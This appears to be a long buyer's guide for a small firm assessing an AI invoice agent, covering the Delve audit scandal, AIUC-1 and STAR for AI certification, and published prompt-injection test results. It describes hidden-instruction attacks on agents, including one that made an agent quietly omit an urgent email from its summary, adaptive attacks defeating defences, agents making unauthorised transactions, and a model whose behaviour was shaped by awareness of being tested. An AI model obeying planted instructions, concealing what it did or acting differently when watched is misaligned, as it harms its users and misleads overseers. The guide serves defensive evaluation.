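Delve later offered every customer a free new audit by an independent, peer-reviewed firm, a free penetration test and a letter from an auditor to show their own customers. It also promised to let customers see its messages with auditors and to label templates more clearly. The new audits could be valuable, because a company with sound controls should pass again. In the same announcement, Delve again denied faking evidence or signing reports.

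Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it in early April. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, told other founders that "we have asked Delve to leave YC" because trust had broken down. Captain Compliance is a partner of one of Delve's competitors, but Infinity Compliance's timeline also lists the split, along with an apology from Kaushik and Delve's claim that it had been the target of a cyberattack. An investor's loss of trust is a bad sign, but Y Combinator did not publish any findings about the audits.

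On 5 April, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran filed an amended class action in a federal court in Texas against Delve, the data company Mercor and the maker of the program LiteLLM. According to ComplianceHub, they allege that Delve had fabricated at least 494 compliance reports since about 2023. This is the number of SOC 2 drafts in the leak, so the complaint should not count as a second source for it. When ComplianceHub described the case in April 2026, no court had found any of the defendants liable.

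Delve's customers had to decide what to tell their own buyers. One of them, Scape, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". That may well be true, since a company can have good security even if the report about it is worthless. But buyers must again rely on the vendor's own statement, which the report was supposed to make unnecessary.

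DeepDelver's account of using Delve's product suggests that buyers can learn more by asking for specific documents than by relying on a security badge. DeepDelver's employer published a Delve trust page that showed its security as complete before it had done any work, and a Delve tool answered about 70% of the questions on buyers' questionnaires, some of them falsely. Many large customers never looked at the report. Others asked for the penetration test report, which didn't exist, or the latest risk assessment, which was a template, and the employer lost several deals because it could not answer them honestly.

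### How the accounting profession checks auditors

A Journal of Accountancy article warned that "fast and easy" promises threaten the credibility of SOC reports in general. Some speed is legitimate, because software can collect evidence faster than a person with a spreadsheet, and a Type 1 report covers only one date. But nobody can honestly finish a Type 2 report on a three-month period in two weeks.

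In May 2026, the AICPA also issued an alert on peer review, the profession's main routine check on firms that sign SOC 2 reports. If a firm does SOC work, the reviewer must select at least one SOC examination to inspect. A reviewer who opens the working papers should notice if they contain no tests.

Reviews happen only every three years, however, and a newly enrolled firm may have about 18 months before its first. A firm that signed 20 reports a month could issue 360 in that time. The firm under review also chooses and pays its reviewer, much as a vendor does with its auditor. A "pass" is therefore weak evidence about a report that the auditor signed after the review.

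### Breaches at vendors with audit reports

LiteLLM is a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Its maker had obtained a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. In late March 2026, attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM and released versions containing code that harvested passwords and keys. According to ComplianceHub, the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, which was long enough for thousands of systems to install them automatically.

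Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was one of the attack's victims. One of the lawsuits against it proposes a class of more than 40,000 people. Mercor was not a Delve customer, and Business Insider reported that only one of the suits named Delve. A real auditor would probably have checked who could publish new versions of LiteLLM, but well-run companies also lose credentials, so the attack doesn't prove that LiteLLM's report was false.

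The second case is closer to the invoice agent. Context AI sold a suite in which users could let AI agents act in their other programs. The agents did this with tokens, digital keys that let a program into an account without the password. As CX Today's *Vercel Customer Data Breach Highlights CX Risks of “Shadow AI” Tools* explains, Context AI found an intruder in its cloud systems in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and informed one customer it believed was affected. It did not learn that the intruder had also taken some users' tokens until after a breach at Vercel, a large web hosting company. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled Context AI's security certifications.

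Nobody has counted all the breaches at Delve's customers, so headlines about these cases don't show whether those customers are unusually unsafe. They look that way partly because reporters were searching for breaches among them. The two known breaches come to about 0.1% of the more than 1,700 customers Delve says it has. That is well below HITRUST's rate, but the comparison is meaningless without a full count.

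Vendors with no connection to Delve have also had breaches. Salesloft, a sales software company that advertised SOC 2 compliance, owned an AI chat agent called Drift. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, and Google's threat researchers said more than 700 organisations might be affected. The victims included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which sell security products and have far more expertise in judging vendors than any small firm. Because the attackers had the tokens, they did not need to trick Drift with a hidden instruction. Narrow permissions limit the damage from this kind of theft, whatever the vendor's audit found.

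### What an audit can be expected to prevent

IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) correctly argues that a SOC 2 report was never a guarantee of security, and auditors say the same in their opinions. An audit can lead a vendor to close old accounts, review software changes and rehearse for a breach, each of which makes some attacks harder. Drift's breach is a single case and does not prove that audits are useless.

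But by the same argument, an audited vendor's clean record isn't evidence that audits work. Only comparing breach rates at audited and unaudited vendors could show how much audits help. Vendors also can't fairly use the badge to suggest safety on the sales page and then say after a breach that it was never a promise of safety. The argument also doesn't answer the allegations against Delve, because a buyer who accepts that an audit leaves some risk still expects the auditor to have carried it out.

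Genuine audits probably reduce ordinary security failures modestly, though nobody has measured the effect well. Between two otherwise identical invoice agents, the firm should choose the one whose vendor has a credible SOC 2 report. But it should not pay much more for that agent or give it wider permissions because of the report.

### Signs of a templated report

Finding some of the faults that DeepDelver described takes no technical knowledge, so the office manager can look for them while following the reading order for a SOC 2 report.

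| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The system description would fit almost any company | Cover the vendor's name and see whether you can still tell what it sells | Some passages on common controls are standard, but not the whole description |
| The auditor signed a Type 2 opinion before the period ended | Compare the two dates | A typing error, which the auditor should correct |
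| A licence number belongs to a different audit firm | If the report prints one, look it up | The same |
| The result has nothing to do with the control beside it | Read ten rows of the test tables | A slip, if it happens only once |
| A control "could not be tested" because an event never happened | Look for news of that event, such as a new head of technology | The event fell outside the period |
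| The description claims more categories than the auditor tested | Search the test tables for each category | None that the buyer should accept without a corrected report |

The last sign comes from a leaked draft. According to DeepDelver, the company claimed all five SOC 2 categories in it, although the tests covered only security. Identical wording is a weaker sign, because auditors follow the AICPA's models and two opinion letters will look alike. If the firm finds the same spelling mistakes in the descriptions and the same unusual test results in two vendors' reports, that is much harder to explain.

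Other faults take an expert to spot. The leaked drafts described the same network protections whichever cloud company the customer used, and only someone who knows those services could judge whether the description was accurate. An office manager also can't tell whether 25 records were enough for a particular test, whether a screenshot proves what the auditor thought it did, or whether an important control is missing from the list. A fabricated report with a careful description and varied results could pass every check in the table. The firm's outside IT provider may be able to help with some of these judgments.

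The office manager can also ask the audit firm whether it issued a report on that vendor for those dates, using contact details from the state licence records rather than the report. This check doesn't depend on reading the report well. The auditor may need the vendor's permission to answer, but an honest vendor has little reason to refuse. Confirmation would rule out a forged or altered report, but the auditor could still have signed it without doing the work.

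## Certificates written for AI agents

Even a genuine SOC 2 report doesn't show whether the invoice agent will obey instructions hidden in white text on an invoice. Two newer schemes try to cover the agent's behaviour as well as the vendor's security. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The other scheme is the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, which includes a public registry.

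### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026, AIUC reproduced the text of its standard alongside its *Response to Consultation*, which it filed with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The text contains 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Outside tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | Limit the data the agent can reach |
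| Security | 10 | 1 | Test the agent against prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | Test for harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Test whether the agent takes unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 | Record who approves changes to the agent |
| Society | 2 | 0 | Prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks |

Under six of the requirements, the vendor must have outside testers check the agent at least every three months. Two of these tests matter most for the invoice agent. In one, testers attack the agent with hidden instructions and similar tricks. In the other, they try to make it misuse the programs it can call, for example by opening restricted records or taking actions nobody authorised. The other four check for made-up facts, harmful answers, off-topic answers and any other risks the vendor has listed.

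The other 45 requirements mix documents with technical safeguards. The accountability requirements mostly call for documents, including three plans for what to do when the agent fails, while the security requirements mostly call for safeguards, such as filters on incoming text and limits on the agent's actions. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, says the auditor must review the product's code, configuration and logs. For the two society requirements, which cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, a vendor can rely on the model developer's own test results. That seems reasonable for an invoice agent, since its vendor would struggle to run such tests itself.

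Unlike SOC 2 and ISO 42001, AIUC-1 requires an outsider to regularly try to trick the finished agent. But its July text sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires vendors to record what the testers found, put someone in charge of each problem and set a deadline for fixing it. AIUC may apply a pass mark of its own, but a buyer can't learn it from the standard.

### Safeguards that vendors can leave out

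AIUC-1 separates what a vendor "should" do from what it "may" do. According to Limebear's article for the voice software company ElevenLabs, *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the standard has 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional.

Several safeguards that the 12-person firm needs are optional. A vendor can choose whether to require a person's approval before the agent does anything sensitive, give each agent its own identity, and log the full chain of what the agent did, including who approved each step. Without that log, the firm might be unable to explain an entry like the 2.14 a.m. change to a supplier's bank details. The entire requirement to let users pause or stop the agent is also optional.

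An invoice agent that pays suppliers without approval and has no stop button could therefore hold an AIUC-1 certificate. The standard does call for the vendor to restrict the agent to approved functions and cap its transactions, but the vendor chooses the cap. A buyer should ask which optional controls the audit covered and still ask the questions about approval and permissions from the eight-question email.

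### Who tests and who audits

Limebear describes a process that takes four to eight weeks. The vendor and AIUC first agree on the scope and look for gaps, which the vendor then fixes. Next, AIUC attacks the agent in its working environment, and finally an outside auditor reviews the evidence.

AIUC decides who may audit. Schellman (2026), a large US firm that also issues ISO 42001 certificates, became the first authorised auditor in February. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. The British certifier BSI audits vendors' policies and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

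The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. The certificate stays valid only if the quarterly testing continues, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, from the maker of Fin, a certified customer-service agent.

Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out two weaknesses in this arrangement. Only AIUC checks the auditors for AIUC-1, whereas national bodies check the certifiers for ISO 42001. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which products to submit and which connected programs and data to include. Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance schemes since SAS 70, advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the report refers only to "the agent", the certificate may not apply to what the buyer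 is using.

### When the agent changes

Under AIUC-1, a vendor must list the kinds of change that need formal approval, such as choosing a different model, rewriting the agent's standing instructions or removing a safeguard. It must also name an approver for each kind and run its own tests on the agent before making the change. The July text doesn't require an outsider to repeat those tests when the agent changes, and the change doesn't make the certificate lapse. A vendor that switches models the day after a quarterly test could sell the changed agent for almost three months before anyone outside the company runs test attacks on it.

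In its filing, AIUC recommends a stricter approach for banks, which is to reassess an agent after a material change, such as a new model version, new instructions, new permissions or newly connected programs. It prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one, which is sensible because a change to the model shouldn't require a fresh audit of data storage. The 12-person firm could likewise ask its vendor for a new prompt injection test whenever the model changes.

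### Certified products

Certified products include ElevenLabs' voice agents and Fin. Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, had its Field Agents certified in May 2026. BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). BlackLine's products are the closest in subject to the invoice agent, but most of its customers are much larger than a 12-person firm.

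These announcements contain little information about how the agents performed. Limebear reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but doesn't report how many they failed. A 1% failure rate would mean about 58 failures, and their seriousness would depend on what the agent did each time.

Fieldguide (2026) went further, announcing in a press release that the certification "validates" that its agents "operate safely" in demanding work. It also quoted AIUC's co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, as saying that auditors can now certify agents as "safe to deploy for enterprises". Yet two months later, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board in a filing that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. The filing is the better guide to what the certificate means. NetSuite's SAS 70 marketing exaggerated in the same way, but in Fieldguide's case AIUC's own co-founder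 contributed.

Small buyers should also check whether a certificate covers the agent they are buying or only the platform it runs on. Companies that build an agent on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, according to Limebear. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it still had to get its own agent certified, which took four weeks. If the vendor of the $100 invoice agent advertises that it "runs on an AIUC-1 certified platform", the agent itself may be untested.

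### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced an offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. The SOC 2 examination covers the vendor's controls, and AIUC-1 adds safeguards and attack tests for a particular agent. The two organisations call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is in a pilot and is due to launch fully in early 2027.

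Only a licensed accounting firm can sign a SOC 2 opinion, and AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates. If both rules carry over, a buyer would probably receive an accountant's report on the vendor's controls, AIUC's certificate, and some description of the tests.

Once the first reports appear, buyers should check whether the accountant's opinion covers the attack tests or only the controls. An opinion that covers the tests would add a second examiner, who is licensed and peer-reviewed. Otherwise, the buyer is relying on AIUC alone to assess the agent's behaviour, as with an ordinary AIUC-1 certificate. The SOC 2 report and the certificate should also cover the same product.

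### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance bases STAR for AI on its AI Controls Matrix, a list of 247 control objectives in 18 domains. As with the SOC 2 criteria, the vendor chooses how to meet each one.

A vendor can appear in the registry at two levels. At Level 1, the vendor assesses itself by answering the alliance's AI-CAIQ questionnaire. At Level 2, an outside firm audits the vendor. Anyone can search the registry for free, which is an advantage over SOC 2, where buyers have to ask each vendor for its report.

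**A Level 1 listing is the vendor's own statement.** The alliance publishes the vendor's answers, but no outside auditor has checked them against the product. A sales page that advertises a "CSA STAR for AI listing" without giving the level may therefore refer only to a form the vendor filled in. The listing still has some value as a public record of what the vendor claimed.

Level 2 is stronger evidence, although it relies heavily on records. The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for companies that build applications on AI models tell auditors to collect existing reports, such as SOC 2, and check whether their scope included AI risks. Auditors should also look for records of attack tests by independent specialists and confirm that an independent audit takes place at least once a year. AIUC, by contrast, runs its own attack tests on the agent.

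The matrix is stricter than AIUC-1 about changes to the agent. It calls for independent assessments on a regular schedule, after significant changes, and when new risks emerge.

### Four questions about any certificate

A buyer can compare these schemes, and any that appear later, by asking whether the scheme tests this product, who pays the tester, whether the vendor publishes results or only a badge, and whether the certificate lapses after a major change.

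| Question | AIUC-1 | STAR for AI, Level 1 | STAR for AI, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it test this product? | Yes, if the scope names it | No | The auditor reviews controls and records of tests |
| Who pays the tester? | The vendor | There is no tester | The vendor pays the auditor |
| Results or only a badge? | Usually a badge; the vendor holds the full report | The vendor's own answers | A registry entry; ask the vendor for the report |
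| Does it lapse after a major change? | Not under the July 2026 text | No; the vendor has to update its answers | Not automatically, but the matrix calls for a new assessment |

AIUC-1 does best on the first question, which matters most for prompt injection. Its main weakness for buyers is on the third. A certified vendor receives a full breakdown of the results in a report that runs to 100 pages, according to the notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo. The vendor also gets a marketing badge, which is all that most small buyers will see.

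The 12-person firm can ask for just the page that defines the scope, the results for prompt injection and unauthorised actions, and the list of optional controls, rather than all 100 pages. Zeltser also recommends asking for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Whether an insurer has reason to be strict

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps the testing honest, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents failed. An ordinary auditor has less at stake, since it gets its fee whether or not the vendor later has a breach.

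The opposing argument is that AIUC earns more as more vendors use its standard, and a strict test would put some of them off. Zeltser cites the security writer Zack Korman, who sees conflicts of interest at every step, and compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies. Companies paid those agencies to rate them, and the arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, before AIUC tests vendors it also helps them fix the gaps it finds, so it is partly judging its own advice. The alliance isn't a neutral source on AIUC-1 either, because it helped develop the standard.

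Which incentive is stronger depends largely on how much of each loss AIUC pays. Suppose AIUC earns $30,000 a year from certifying and insuring one vendor, and a weak agent has a 5% chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected claim is $50,000, so if AIUC paid the whole loss, it would lose $20,000 a year on average and should turn the vendor away. If other insurers paid 90% of the loss, AIUC's expected share would be $5,000, and it would make $25,000 a year on average by certifying the weak agent. According to the podcast notes, the cover comes through Lloyd's of London, a market where insurers share risks, so AIUC may well not bear the full cost. The other insurers would also have reasons to want strict tests, but they don't run them.

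The insurance gives AIUC no direct reason to be strict with certified vendors that don't buy it. It also gives AIUC little reason to guard against losses that never become claims. A small firm that loses $3,000 to a hidden instruction may never find out, or may decide the money isn't worth pursuing, and in either case the insurer pays nothing.

AIUC's insurance gives it an advantage over a certifier with no money at stake, but it isn't enough reason to trust the certificate without seeing the results. AIUC has disclosed its commercial interest, and warned in its filing that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create false confidence.

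### Evidence that the certificates reduce harm

Neither scheme seems to have a published comparison of the incident rates of certified and uncertified agents yet. AIUC-1 is too new for a good one. If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would need to follow about 1,100 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Probably fewer than 1,100 agents hold an AIUC-1 certificate.

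Simply comparing certified vendors with uncertified ones could also mislead, because the vendors that apply may already be more careful than the rest, or less careful, as Edelman thought was the case with TRUSTe's seal.

AIUC could produce better evidence by checking whether agents that do badly in its tests go on to cause more losses. It has quarterly test results for every certified agent and should learn of insurance claims against the agents it covers. Publishing this comparison would help buyers more than publishing the number of tests an agent has taken.

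## Test results, and trials a buyer can run

Test results are the most direct evidence of how an agent behaves, because they record what it did when given a job. Few vendors publish any, but the companies that develop the models now publish many. Their reports include success rates from 0% to 57% for the same model, so the 12-person firm needs to know how such a figure was produced before a vendor quotes one.

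### How testers measure attacks and mistakes

A prompt injection test starts with an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox. Testers plant an instruction in something the agent will read, and decide in advance which harmful action would count as a successful attack. They run the agent in a simulated mailbox or accounting program, and another program checks whether the agent took that action.

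Test results depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Testers can replay a fixed list of old attacks, which takes little effort and makes products easy to compare. But a developer can train its model to resist the attacks on the list without making it much better at resisting new ones. Adaptive attackers see how the agent responds, change the text and try again. They may be people or an AI model trained for the job.

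Testers can calculate the attack success rate by attempt or by scenario. If they make 200 attempts in each of ten scenarios and one attempt works in each scenario, the rate is 0.5% of attempts but 100% of scenarios. Both figures are accurate, and a vendor will probably quote the lower one on its sales page.

Testers can check for harmful mistakes without staging an attack. They set a task that could easily go wrong, perhaps with an ambiguous instruction or two similar files, and check what the agent sent, changed or bought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such tests in simulated email, messaging and sales programs. With OpenAI's standard instructions on when to ask for approval, the model caused an unintended outcome 3.0% of the time. The rate for unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately tricky, so an agent handling ordinary invoices should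 do better, but even this new model sometimes spent money without permission.

### Published results from late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on a benchmark (a standard set of tests) from Gray Swan, a company that organises attack competitions. The benchmark replays about 1,800 attacks that people wrote against earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers several tougher tests. In the table, "safeguards" means extra programs that look for hidden instructions or block risky actions.

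| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Off | 0.1% |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Off | 1.0% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| Fable 5.1, operating a web browser | 10 | Off | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, operating a web browser | 10 | On | No successes in 110 scenarios |
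| Fable 5.1, operating a computer screen | 200 | On | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Off | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | On | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |

The high coding figures come from an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic reasonably considers this much more generous to the attacker than real conditions, since a criminal rarely gets to practise on the exact task a victim will give the agent. In the part of the benchmark closest to the invoice agent, where an agent calls other programs, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0% even with 15 attempts. That is encouraging, but the attackers had written those attacks for other models.

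OpenAI also ran its own automated test, in which Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 3%, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The gap may exist partly because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker from the same project as the one in its test. A vendor's own test could overstate its agent's resistance to attacks in the same way.

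When a filter detects a sensitive subject such as hacking in a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. The switch should happen less often with invoices, but a vendor that names its model should also name any model that can answer in its place.

These figures are already slightly out of date, because Anthropic released the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after the card (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

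### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of these defences, the originally reported success rate was near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

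One group of defences changed the instructions given to the model, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks did so more than 95% of the time. Another group used separate filters to detect suspicious text. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time, partly because a successful attack could look like an ordinary office note.

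Nasr and colleagues also recruited more than 500 people to attack some of the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 69%, while the people collectively succeeded in all of them. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the automated ones could sometimes see a filter's confidence score, which a criminal writing to a small firm probably couldn't. Filters are still worth having because they stop crude attacks. But a vendor that has tested its agent only against known attacks has learned little about how the agent would fare against someone who keeps trying.

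*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results.

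These rates are probably higher than a typical outsider would achieve, because the participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause. But each attack had only one turn to work, and a real attacker could send a second email.

Some attacks also worked on many models. The researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. An attacker therefore may not need to know which model a vendor rents.

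In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message gave no sign of it. In one, a user asked about urgent emails, and a planted instruction made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An office manager who checks only the agent's summary could miss such an attack.

Models have improved since these studies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier round of testing in which most agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts in nearly every situation tested. On the current Gray Swan benchmark, attackers' success rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for OpenAI's previous model to 8.5% for Astra. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attackers with 200 attempts could beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 57.1% of cases when it was operating a computer with safeguards on. In Anthropic's September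 test of Fable 5.1, the comparable figure was 14% (two of 14 scenarios), although the attackers in the two tests may not have been equally strong.

Attackers have improved too. In the coding test without safeguards, Gray Swan's older automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, while its newer one succeeded in 56.87% on the same 40 scenarios. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an outside researcher's attack that reportedly worked 80% of the time against an Anthropic coding product with its main safeguard on.

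### What a rate per attempt means over a year

If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, and the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the others, the probability that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |

A rate that sounds negligible can therefore become a serious risk if attackers keep trying. But if the 12-person firm receives only five such emails a year, a 1% rate gives it about a 5% chance of a successful attack that year. The firm can't learn from a vendor's test how many attacks to expect.

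Attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some scenarios were easy to attack while others resisted almost every attack, so further attempts at the hard ones added little.

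Anthropic's browser test shows the same clustering. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 26 of the 110 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only ten did. Within those ten, 29% of attempts succeeded, so the overall average of 2.64% would understate the risk to a firm whose work resembled one of them.

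Attackers can also improve their odds with practice. A 1% success rate might mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred works every time. In the second case, someone who finds that attack can keep using it. Anyone can subscribe to a $100 agent, practise on it, and send the email that worked to the vendor's other customers. Anthropic makes a similar point about one email sent to a thousand inboxes. The 12-person firm may be too small for anyone to single out, but it could still receive an attack that has already worked on the same agent.

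### Why a model's result may not apply to the vendor's agent

A vendor that rents its model from a developer may answer a question about testing by sending the developer's system card. The card is relevant because a vendor that starts with a weak model has more work to do. But the vendor changes several things that affect the test results.

An attack's success rate depends partly on what the agent can operate. In February, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer screen instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. An invoice agent that calls the accounting program directly could have a very different rate from one that clicks through the program's web pages, even if both use the same model.

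The vendor also writes the agent's standing instructions. OpenAI tested its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without its policy on asking for approval. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. A vendor that rents a model and writes careless instructions could lose much of the benefit of the developer's work.

Safeguards may differ as well. Anthropic runs its detectors for hidden instructions in many of its own products, but a buyer shouldn't assume that these detectors protect a product another company has built on Anthropic's model. The firm should ask the vendor which safeguards were on during the developer's tests and which are on in the invoice agent.

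A vendor can also do better than the developer's figures by limiting the agent's permissions, which is another reason to ask for tests of the finished agent.

When a vendor supplies such a test, the buyer should find out how many scenarios it covered and whether the testers adapted their attacks. In the invented answer from the eight-question email, an outside firm made 400 attempts and 12 worked. Those attempts would be better evidence if they were spread over 40 tasks than if they all targeted one. The test report should also give the model version, the permissions and the safeguards, and describe what happened in the 12 successes, because an altered bank account is far worse than an odd sentence in a memo field.

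### A trial for the 12-person firm

The firm can run a useful trial itself with one month's subscription and perhaps a day of the office manager's time, although it can't reproduce a professional attack test.

The manager should start with a new mailbox and a separate test company in the accounting program, with no connection to the bank. The agent gets its own login, which lets it draft bills and read one mail folder. Old invoices make good test data once someone has changed the names, amounts and account numbers.

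The data should look real, because models can sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently. An invoice from "Test Supplier 1" for $123.45, for example, is an avoidable clue. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from one safety audit. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

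The manager should test access first, before the agent processes anything, by logging in with the agent's account and trying to edit a supplier, open the payroll, release a payment and delete a record. The accounting program should refuse all four. If the agent connects with a digital key rather than a password, the manager can read the key's list of permissions and ask the accounting program's support staff to confirm what it allows. Checking the screens alone is not enough because, as the PocketOS deletion showed, a limit that applies on screen may not apply to commands sent by programs.

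Next, the manager gives the agent 50 invoices, 40 ordinary and ten awkward, having written down the correct result for each. Otherwise it is tempting to accept whatever the agent produces as reasonable. These are some awkward cases to include:

| Awkward case | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The same invoice arrives twice, the second time as a scan | Draft one bill and flag the duplicate |
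| Two suppliers have nearly identical names | Choose the right one or ask |
| A covering email gives new bank details | Leave the supplier record alone and tell the manager |
| The lines don't add up to the total | Flag the difference |
| The supplier isn't in the accounting program | Ask before doing anything else |
| A credit note looks like an invoice | Record money owed to the firm, not by it |
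| The scan is too faint to read | Say so, without guessing the amount |

Another test invoice can include a visible, harmless request, such as a note asking for a particular word in the memo field. If the agent follows the request, it has taken an instruction from a supplier's document, and the vendor should explain why. If it ignores the note, the firm has learned very little, because a skilled attacker would send something less obvious. The firm should leave serious attack tests to specialists who have the vendor's permission.

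To check the approval step, the manager should reject one payment, leave another unanswered overnight, and let the agent start automatically if it has that feature. No payment should become ready to send in any of these cases. The approval screen should also show the supplier's account number beside the original invoice, so the manager has the information needed to judge the payment.

The trial should also test the manager who approves payments. A colleague can slip two wrong payments into a batch of 40 without telling the manager which ones. If the manager approves either one, the approval step offers less protection than it seems to, even if the software works perfectly. Smaller batches may help the manager catch errors.

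The manager should then compare the agent's log with the change history in the accounting program. The two should match, including the times, and the log should show which email led to each change. The agent's own summary can't replace this check, because the successful attacks in the competition usually left no trace in the agent's final message.

When the manager tests the stop button, the agent may finish the invoice it is working on but should not start another. Removing the agent's access in the mail and accounting programs should make its next job fail. Someone else at the firm should practise both steps, because the manager will sometimes be away.

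The firm should keep the invoices and correct answers, and repeat the trial whenever the vendor changes the model, instructions, connected programs or permissions. Repeating it every quarter is also sensible, since a vendor may not announce every change. Adding a few new invoices each time can reveal problems that the original set missed.

### What a clean trial can establish

If the agent handles all 50 invoices correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. An agent that fails 5.8% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 50 independent trials without a failure, so the firm can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than 5.8%. When no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

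| Clean trials | Highest error rate consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

For a firm with 200 invoices a month, a 6% error rate would mean 12 wrong drafts and a 1% rate would mean two. The ten awkward cases alone are too few to rule out a high failure rate. If the agent gets one of the 50 wrong, the upper limit on its error rate rises to about 9%.

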